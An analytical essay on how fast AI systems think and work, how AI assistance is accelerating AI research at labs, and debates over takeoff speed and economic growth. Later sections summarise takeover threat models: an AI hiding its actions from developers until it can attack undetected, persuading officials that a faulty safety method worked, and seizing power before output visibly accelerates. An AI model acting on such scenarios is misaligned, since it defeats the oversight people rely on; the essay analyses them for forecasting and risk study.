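Specialised chips give a larger speed-up. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. The service runs an existing model on different hardware, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster*. Cerebras makes each of the chips from a whole silicon wafer, which reduces the time spent passing results between chips. It also runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second, which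 VentureBeat (2026) reports is 23 times as fast as the median provider.

Other chip makers compete for the same customers. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is very fast but holds little, so a large model needs many chips. Nvidia now has its own chip in the Groq line, the Groq 3 LPX, which went into full production in August, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026).

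Small models reach the highest speeds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a cut-down coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. AI Driven Office lists a chip from the start-up Taalas that runs the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 17,000 tokens a second, more than 5,000 times as fast as speech. A model that small can't do most of the work people now give to leading models.

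These chips have also changed how much speed companies can gain by running fewer copies of a model. Aschenbrenner expected companies to be able to run about 100 million automated researchers, or a million at about 100 times human speed instead of about 5. If only memory and arithmetic mattered, providers could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token. Delays between chips prevent this on ordinary hardware, and Erdil estimates that a model like GPT-4 could never exceed about 106 tokens a second on H100s, less than twice its economical speed. Running fewer copies on such hardware could not have produced Aschenbrenner's twentyfold speed-up, but Ultrafast already provides most of it by other means.

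### Why tokens per second mislead

Most leading models write out a long chain of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Users can choose how much reasoning the model does. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of office work, coding and science.

| Effort setting | Score | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts |
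|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 19.2 | 200 |

The model's output speed is nearly the same at every effort setting, but a task takes six times as long at the maximum setting as at the lowest. At maximum effort, the model produces about 50,000 tokens per task, which would take a person nearly five hours to say aloud. Going from high to maximum effort more than doubles the time and raises the score by two points.

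The spread between models is even wider. The top-ranked model in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, takes 41.5 minutes per task. GPT-6 Luna at low effort takes 0.6 minutes, according to the company's *Comparison of Models*. These times cover only the model's output, so a task that also involves running programs or waiting for websites takes longer.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. A larger vocabulary lets each token cover more characters, but each step then takes more computation. Two models that produce the same number of tokens per second can therefore write ordinary text at different speeds. Long documents also slow a model down, because it has to refer back to more text for every new token. In tests by Epoch AI, this slowdown steepened much more with length in OpenAI's GPT models than in Anthropic's Claude models.

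### Effective speed

A better measure is effective speed, which compares times for the same piece of work:

$$\text{effective speed} = \frac{\text{human time for the task}}{\text{model's time for the task}}$$

If a task takes a person 8 hours and a model 30 minutes, the model's effective speed is 16 times the person's. The model's time is the number of tokens it needs divided by its output speed, plus any time it spends waiting for tools. Effective speed rises when the model produces tokens faster, needs fewer of them or waits less.

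To convert an output speed into an effective speed, we need to know how many tokens a model uses to replace a second of human work. Estimates differ by a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second, which is somewhat slower than speech. Chan and colleagues put a human working day of research at about 500,000 tokens, or about 17 a second if the day is eight hours long.

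| How many tokens equal a second of human work | Model at 50 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (inner monologue) | 30 times human speed | 450 times |
| 3 (speech) | 17 times | 250 times |
| 17 (tokens an AI uses to do research) | 3 times | 43 times |

The last row is the most relevant to forecasts because it is based on the work done rather than a guess about people's thoughts. On this estimate, a leading model at standard speed does research only about three times as fast as a person. To reach 50 times human speed, a figure some forecasters use for automated researchers, it would have to produce nearly 900 tokens a second. But 500,000 tokens is only a rough average. A model that took a wrong approach and had to start again could easily use several times as many, while one that found the answer immediately might use a few thousand.

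The calculation also assumes that the model never waits. Suppose the 8-hour task above takes the model 20 minutes of producing tokens and 10 minutes of waiting for programs to run. Producing tokens 14 times as fast cuts the total from 30 minutes to about 11.4. Effective speed rises from 16 to 42, a factor of 2.6 rather than 14. Even if the model produced tokens instantly, the 10 minutes of waiting would limit its effective speed to 48.

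A test by Cerebras shows a similar gap between output speed and task speed. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) rates the service's output speed at 11 times that of Claude Fable 5. But tbreak reports that when both models answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, Sol took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol was therefore seven times as fast, with comparable accuracy. It probably used more tokens per question, spent some time on delays that faster output doesn't shorten, or both.

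Good measurements of effective speed are scarce, because speed tests usually time only the models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gets more of the tasks right. Astra's effective speed is 12 if a person would need an eight-hour working day for such a task, but only 1 if a person would also need 40 minutes. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, not the AI, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon might take ten minutes or ten hours to do a task that takes a person eight hours.

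AI models can also run around the clock. A person who works 40 hours a week works less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so an AI with an effective speed of 3 that never stops does about 13 times as much sequential work in a calendar week as that person. A claim that AIs think "ten times as fast as humans" is ambiguous unless it specifies working hours or calendar time.

### Would people choose speed or quality?

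In a 2024 argument about whether AI would make wars more frequent, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how fast AI systems would think. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5, yet people often preferred it because its answers were better. He expected people to keep accepting slower models in return for better decisions on the hardest and most important tasks, such as running a company, and the models to settle within 10 to 100 times human latency. He thought some very important tasks might even take AIs longer than they take people.

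Greenblatt expected AIs to think more than 10 times as fast as humans before humans became obsolete, and far faster later on. He predicted that in the near term people would pay for models that generate tokens much faster than humans, and that many applications would favour speed over quality. He argued that once the economy was doubling every few weeks, people would have to design and build things so quickly that AIs would need to think far faster than humans. He also suggested that thinking speeds might rise about 1,000-fold.

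The two forecasts overlap. An AI working at 30 times human speed when most jobs became automated would fit both, so a measurement between 10 and 100 times human speed can't show which is right. They differ on whether demand will push AI speed up or down, and on what happens later.

Barnett has been right about what people choose on hard tasks. The top-ranked model is one of the slowest per task, and users who want its best answers wait over three minutes before it begins to reply. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the models with the fastest output, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, are not among the most intelligent. If Chan and colleagues' token count is about right, leading models at standard speed do research well within ten times human speed, as Barnett expected.

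His reason was only half right, though. Better models have taken extra time mostly because they reason for longer. Output speeds have held steady or risen, although he expected better models to be bigger and produce tokens more slowly. This matters for his forecast because users can turn reasoning down and developers can make it more efficient. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on computer tasks in about half the time, so one generation of progress improved both speed and quality.

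Greenblatt was right that people would pay for speed. Erdil could match the speeds and prices on the market in 2024 only by assuming that a token's value to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed. On that assumption, a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started selling faster versions of leading models. The Ultrafast service fits Barnett's view especially poorly, since it offers the same quality at up to 14 times the speed. If each second of human research work takes 17 tokens, the service runs at about 43 times human speed, which is near the middle of Barnett's range on a logarithmic scale and well above Greenblatt's minimum.

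Faster chips won't necessarily shorten the wait for an answer. A company with chips 14 times as fast can get the same answer in a fourteenth of the time, or wait as long as before and get 14 times as much reasoning. A programmer fixing a bug usually benefits more from the quick answer, but when a company is deciding whether to build a \$10 billion factory, an extra hour of thought matters very little compared with a mistake. Barnett's argument is strongest for decisions like this, which are large, rare and hard to reverse.

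Greenblatt's later period is harder to judge, because nobody has seen an economy that doubles every few weeks. Ours takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled in a week and each doubling still needed as long a chain of decisions, the decision-makers would have to be about 1,200 times as fast, close to his 1,000-fold figure. But the chain might be much shorter, because AIs could make many of those decisions in parallel and builders could copy existing factories without redesigning them. Barnett replied that physics might favour very large, slow models as easily as small, fast ones. Today's hardware doesn't clearly favour either. Cerebras can run a trillion-parameter model at nearly 1,000 tokens a second, and a chip built for a model less than a hundredth of that size generates them 17 times as fast.

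## Does research speed up as much as the researchers do?

AI researchers that think quickly still have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments that can't run any faster. If the researchers think 50 times as fast, the thinking takes 1.6 days but the waiting still takes 20. The project then takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinkers would have to wait 20 days, so the project can't become more than 5 times faster.

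Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The result depends heavily on how long the waiting takes. The same researchers would finish 20 times sooner only if thinking filled 97 of the original 100 days.

However, the law applies to a project with a fixed list of steps, and faster thinkers might change the list. With more time to think about each experiment, they could design it better, stop it early when it was clearly failing, or find a smaller one that answered the same question. Any of these would shorten the 20 days too.

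### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue that fast AI researchers would speed up AI research far more than the 100-day example suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, who disagreed with Barnett about AI speeds in the last section, wrote most of the essay. He compares three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
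|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading company's after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI takes over its research, with 200,000 AIs that each do 50 subjective years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt adjusts the number of chips so that all three companies have the same total computing power for the whole period.

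Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. AutomatedCorp has as large an advantage over NormalCorp in working time, and a larger one in number of researchers. So anyone who thinks NormalCorp would progress ten times faster than SlowCorp should expect at least a similar gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, unless the two steps differ in some relevant way. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

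The progress multiplier of 20 applies only to software. AI also improves because companies train it with more compute, and faster researchers don't make chip factories run faster. If software and training compute had contributed equally to earlier progress, making software improve 20 times as fast would make overall AI progress about 10.5 times as fast. That pace might not last, because improvements get harder to find. Still, if the multiplier exceeded 20, Greenblatt finds it somewhat hard to see how the following year could bring less than three years of AI progress.

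His researchers also don't have to think 50 times as fast as humans. The figure of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, which leaves about 17 times human speed during working hours. Part of that comes from better coordination and from passing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues estimate, 17 times human speed requires about 290 tokens a second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service already produces up to 750. The speed is therefore the least speculative part of AutomatedCorp. It is much less certain that 200,000 AIs would each be as good as one of the world's 100 best researchers.

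### Why the two steps might differ

Under Amdahl's law, slowing researchers down affects a project more than speeding them up by the same factor. In the 100-day project, researchers who thought 50 times more slowly would need 4,000 days of thinking and 20 of waiting, so the project would take 40 times as long. Researchers who thought 50 times faster would speed it up only 4.6 times. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would be only a few times faster than NormalCorp.

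Greenblatt answers by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do but have as much compute. In their version of the comparison between companies, AutomatedCorp would work at our speed. Speeding up to our level would help them greatly, so we would need a specific reason to believe that the gains stop at the speed humans happen to have.

This is a good answer to a vague suspicion that returns must diminish somewhere. But the aliens could also look at how they spend their time. They would spend 99.5% of the 100-day project thinking, so they could correctly predict a huge gain from thinking faster, while humans who spend 80% of their time thinking could correctly predict a modest one. Greenblatt accepts that such evidence could break the symmetry, but he doubts that anyone could get it reliably without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

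Another objection is that large groups duplicate work, so going from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers multiplies useful labour by much less than 50. Greenblatt allows for this by making SlowCorp only five times smaller than NormalCorp. In effect, he assumes that useful labour grows with the number of staff to the power of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so it roughly triples each time. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage then comes from speed, which fits the earlier point that adding researchers can't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

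A week is also an awkward length for human work, since people need days just to get started. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead, but concedes that the gap between a week and a year is probably harsher than the gap between a year and 50 years. Losing its few best researchers may also hurt a company more than raising everyone else to their level would help it. For both reasons, the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp may be larger than the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, so a tenfold difference in the first would be weaker evidence for a tenfold gain in the second.

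The last of these objections is that labs are already organised around their present mix of labour and compute, so much more labour alone would add little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much grows hardly any more. Greenblatt doubts that AI labs have balanced labour and compute so closely. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current boom, and the added compute remained useful throughout. Companies also can't hire much faster human researchers at any price, so they have never been able to choose the ideal mix.

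### Experiments at full size

A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* commented that this history tests the wrong quantity. Progress may be limited by the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Labs have used much of their extra compute to make those models larger, so each full-size experiment takes more compute and the number they can run has not grown in the same way. If so, the ten-million-fold growth in compute doesn't show that researchers can make do with fewer large experiments each.

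Greenblatt replies, with low confidence, that a lab could choose to build smaller models. If AutomatedCorp limited its largest training run to about $10^{25}$ operations, it would have enough compute to run many experiments near that size. It would give up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which he equates with slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would make that up in less than three months.

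The reader agreed that this might work, but doubted that small experiments can reveal everything. Researchers could hardly have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because GPT-2 wasn't capable enough to learn to reason or use tools.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, provides some evidence of this problem. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work, designing every experiment themselves. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. This is only one case, but it is the kind of failure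 that would make a lab wait for large experiments.

### Can labour replace compute?

A common way to combine the two inputs is to multiply them:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the compute available for experiments. Greenblatt used these exponents in a 2026 model. With compute fixed, doubling the labour makes progress 46% faster, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Each further gain takes more labour than the last, but there is no ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law.

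We can use this equation to check his earlier guess of a 20-fold speed-up at AutomatedCorp. Its researchers are 50 times as fast, and its larger workforce adds about another factor of three, so it has roughly 160 times as much useful labour as NormalCorp. Raising 160 to the power of 0.55 gives a speed-up of about 16. His guess is therefore reasonable if we add a little because the researchers are also better, provided the equation still holds with far more labour than any lab has had.

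The data don't settle whether research would speed up as much as the researchers do. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes, so more of one could make up for less of the other. When they adjusted for the growing size of the largest models, the two became complements, so labour achieved little without compute. The answer depended on the same question about full-size experiments that Greenblatt and his reader disagreed about.

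### Forty-five times the code

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic gave the amount of code contributed per engineer per day. In the third quarter of 2026 it was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from below 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and humans still supervised it, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of the research alone.

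Code output has grown much faster than progress. In June, Anthropic said that code per engineer in the second quarter was 8 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Even then, Anthropic warned that the factor of 8 almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

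One reason for the gap is that making code easier to write encourages people to do less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, which means nobody had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting the fixes as four extra years of research output would therefore be a mistake.

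Faster coding also moves the delay elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that staff now produce many more ideas and tools than they can pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company doesn't expect overall progress to increase as much.

People also still make most of the judgments about what to try. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the limit on progress is the best researchers' judgment, faster coding helps them test more ideas but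 doesn't improve the ideas they test.

### From code to productivity

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become from the amount of code they wrote. In his model, a researcher divides time between coding and everything else, and AI makes coding $g$ times as fast. If coding took up a share $\beta$ of the time before AI, total productivity rises by a factor of

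$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1-\beta\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. If it can't substitute at all, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would have no use for more than twice as much code, however quickly they could write it. The table shows the productivity gain in two cases, assuming researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time optimally.

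| How well code replaces other work | Code output rises 8-fold | Code output rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Badly ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 2.7 times as productive | 3.7 times |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Well ($\sigma = 2$) | 2.9 times | 12 times |

The eightfold rise implies almost the same productivity whichever elasticity is right, but the 45-fold rise is compatible with productivity estimates from about 4 to 12. Counting code is therefore a less informative way to estimate productivity as Claude writes more of it. The calculation also assumes that researchers don't waste code, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A reader of his note who works on products said they now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

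Surveys have similar problems. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about 4 times as much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and didn't measure any clear kind of productivity. METR (2026) surveyed people about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

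### How much faster is AI progress?

A more direct method is to measure how quickly the models improve. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, which is a progress multiplier of about two.

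*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. The tests mostly have clear answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

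Outsiders can't properly check how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. The public wording was true for that indicator but made the acceleration sound smaller than it was.

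Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the increase in labour behind it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

1. Researchers improve software, while training compute grows on its own schedule. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
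2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't increase, the rise in labour has to be the square of the rise in software progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so staying at the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra allows for this by raising the estimate to about 10 times.

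Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, close to the estimate of 10. Cotra compares the result to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. But the agreement may be partly luck. The first estimate relies on several rough assumptions, and the second is self-reported, a kind of figure that has tended to be too high in surveys.

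The assumption about experiments may also be wrong. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles the pace of progress, whereas labour alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to have the same effect. After allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

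Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks must be false because extra labour has already doubled the pace of research. That follows if compute for experiments stayed roughly on its earlier trend. If it doubled along with the labour, the pace could have doubled even if neither input can replace the other at all.

Davidson himself thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. Suppose Cotra is right that researchers are effectively ten times as fast, and that software improves about three times as fast as a result. Amdahl's law fits this if 76% of research was thinking, and so does an equation that gives labour and compute equal weight. The two then diverge:

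| Speed-up of researchers | Software progress under Amdahl's law | Software progress with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 50 times | 3.9 times | 7.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.2 times | 32 times |

The two accounts disagree about whether most of the gains from faster researchers have already happened or are still to come. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the view that most have already happened, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The acceleration has surprised well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, even though he argues in his slow-corporations essay that the gains would be very large once AI does all the research.

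### From software to physical technology

AI research is unusually easy to speed up because most of it happens on computers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra proposes applying the progress multiplier to physical technology instead. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring.

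On the fast view, AI first spends several months improving its own software, while physical technology changes little. The resulting superintelligence then takes months, weeks or even days to develop inventions that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light.

On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but machines have to take over the physical work behind AI, including making chips, as well as the software work. Progress therefore builds up more gradually, and people see its physical effects before AI can replace scientists completely. Even on this view, the world would become unrecognisable within a few years. Many sceptics about AI risk hold a third view, that automating science makes research modestly faster or only keeps it from slowing down.

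By Amdahl's law, if half the time in a materials project goes on making and testing samples, infinitely fast thinking can only double its pace. The fast view therefore also requires faster physical work, which would have to speed up 50 times to fit a century of progress into a year. Better robots might provide part of that speedup, but they take time to build. The fast view is more plausible if a superintelligence could skip most of the tests because it understood materials well enough to predict the results. We don't know how far that is possible, and we can't learn much about it from data on AI research, since a failed software test usually uses only computer time.

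The size of the multiplier matters a great deal for conflict between countries. A country with a six-month lead in AI would be two years ahead in technology if the multiplier were 4, and 200 years ahead if it were 400. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably let one country impose its will on all the others. But the country would still have to build the weapons it had designed before its rivals caught up or attacked.

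On the fast view, people outside the AI companies would also get very little warning from physical technology, because it would advance at roughly its old pace until AI was already far more capable than any human scientist.

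## Would economic output accelerate before the decisive events?

If new physical technology gave people little warning of very capable AI, faster economic growth might still give them some. In growth models, AI changes the world mainly by producing things, so its largest effects arrive together with faster growth. In models of faster minds, however, AI could do years of planning before anyone had time to build another factory. It could then do something decisive, such as seizing power, while the world economy was still growing at about 3% a year.

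### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicts that world output will complete a four-year doubling before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. If he is right, people will live through several years of obvious upheaval before growth reaches 100% a year.

His argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so someone will build it sooner. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still have enormous effects. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could probably have spent half as much on an AI that would transform the economy but couldn't take over the world, and made huge profits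 for six months.

Past growth modestly supports the view that economic output would accelerate before the decisive events. According to AI Impacts, since about 3000 BC world output has never doubled over a period of any length without first doubling over a period four times as long. But steady growth always meets this condition, so only the great accelerations are real evidence. Output met the condition during the Industrial Revolution but probably did not several thousand years earlier, as farming spread. These two cases, both based on rough estimates, are weak evidence of what will happen next time.

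### Steady progress can still look sudden

World output could fail Christiano's test even if AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total growth until it is nearly powerful enough to transform the economy. Christiano answered with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output. In this model, world output just passes the test if AI's output triples every year.

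The table extends his model to faster rates, assuming that human output grows by 3% a year. It shows world growth in each of the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

| AI output each year | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 2.2-fold | Yes |
| Quadruples | 4% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 1.7-fold | No |
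| Grows tenfold | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 1.3-fold | No |

The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth a year. With tenfold growth, AI produces only about 1% as much as humans do a year before the great doubling starts, and an economist looking at world output up to then would see almost nothing unusual.

Christiano guessed that AI's output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote this, but he expected several things to slow the transition. Humans and AIs are more productive together than apart, which would make AI's effects visible earlier, and it takes time to build chips and run experiments. On the other hand, few people work on AI research, so AI could transform that field once it matched the labour of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. He raised his estimate of the chance of failing his test from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all the added probability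 on cases close to the dividing line.

### Normal growth until a sudden end

Yudkowsky rejects the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he wrote that he expected world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly".

His main example is the chimpanzee, which he says has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but much less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment. He also points out that feedback loops have thresholds. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after 10,000 generations. In an almost identical reactor where each produces 1.001, it is about 22,000 times stronger. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold.

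An AI's incentives could also change abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its developers would still have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it. If it became able to hide everything, it could attack without that risk. People might therefore never see a smaller attack before the one that defeated them.

Christiano replies to the first example that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. Language models so far support his view, since people have paid to use systems that could do only part of a job and have found more uses for them with each improvement. The threshold arguments are harder to answer, because a takeover requires only one system to cross the threshold, while growth in world output requires millions of businesses to change what they do.

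Yudkowsky also thinks regulation would keep useful AI from raising output much. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Governments could raise output greatly by allowing more housing and migration, yet they forbid both, and he expects them to forbid AIs from building houses as well.

He doesn't think the order of events would affect the outcome. Even if AI doubled world output over four years, he would expect a more capable AI to kill everyone afterwards. The order matters a great deal to people who think humanity could use those four years to prepare.

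### The point of no return

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo focuses on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, rather than the catastrophe itself. This point might come when a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training one, and the visible disaster might follow years later.

Kokotajlo's central argument is that AI's capabilities would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time. So anyone who uses GDP to estimate when the danger will arrive has to explain why the two would come together. He thinks the point of no return would probably come first, though he accepts that it might come years after growth speeds up.

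Political or military success might take less time than economic change. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and a new product can take longer than that to displace its competitors. If an AI's developers had used a faulty safety method, the AI might succeed without conquest, just by persuading officials that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that powerful AI existed but contributed little to output.

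Cost is another reason. An AI that costs \$1 million a day to run might be worth the price to a political faction, but it would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. That could change quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same AI would cost about \$77,000 a day after one year, \$5,900 after two and \$460 after three. High costs alone would therefore delay its use as an ordinary worker by about three years, which is still long enough for a coup.

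Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a historical parallel. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output didn't grow much faster until the nineteenth century. Christiano objected that growth in Europe had already sped up by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo answered that the world as a whole had seen similar bursts before, so observers could have dismissed this one as noise. But he conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought.

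His most damaging case against the doubling test involves an AI that costs \$10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return comes while it is still too expensive to affect the economy. Its cost then falls, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This transition passes Christiano's test, but anyone who waited for growth to speed up before acting would have acted too late.

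### Slow adoption and missing output

Companies need time to reorganise around AI even after it can do a job. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reviewed research on steam engines, electric motors and computers, and found that such technologies can lower output at first because restructuring is expensive.

If a company takes two years to reorganise and METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, the best AI systems at the end will handle tasks about 48 times as long as the best systems could at the start. The company can switch to a newer model in an afternoon, but its procedures and staff would still be adapted to what AI could do two years earlier.

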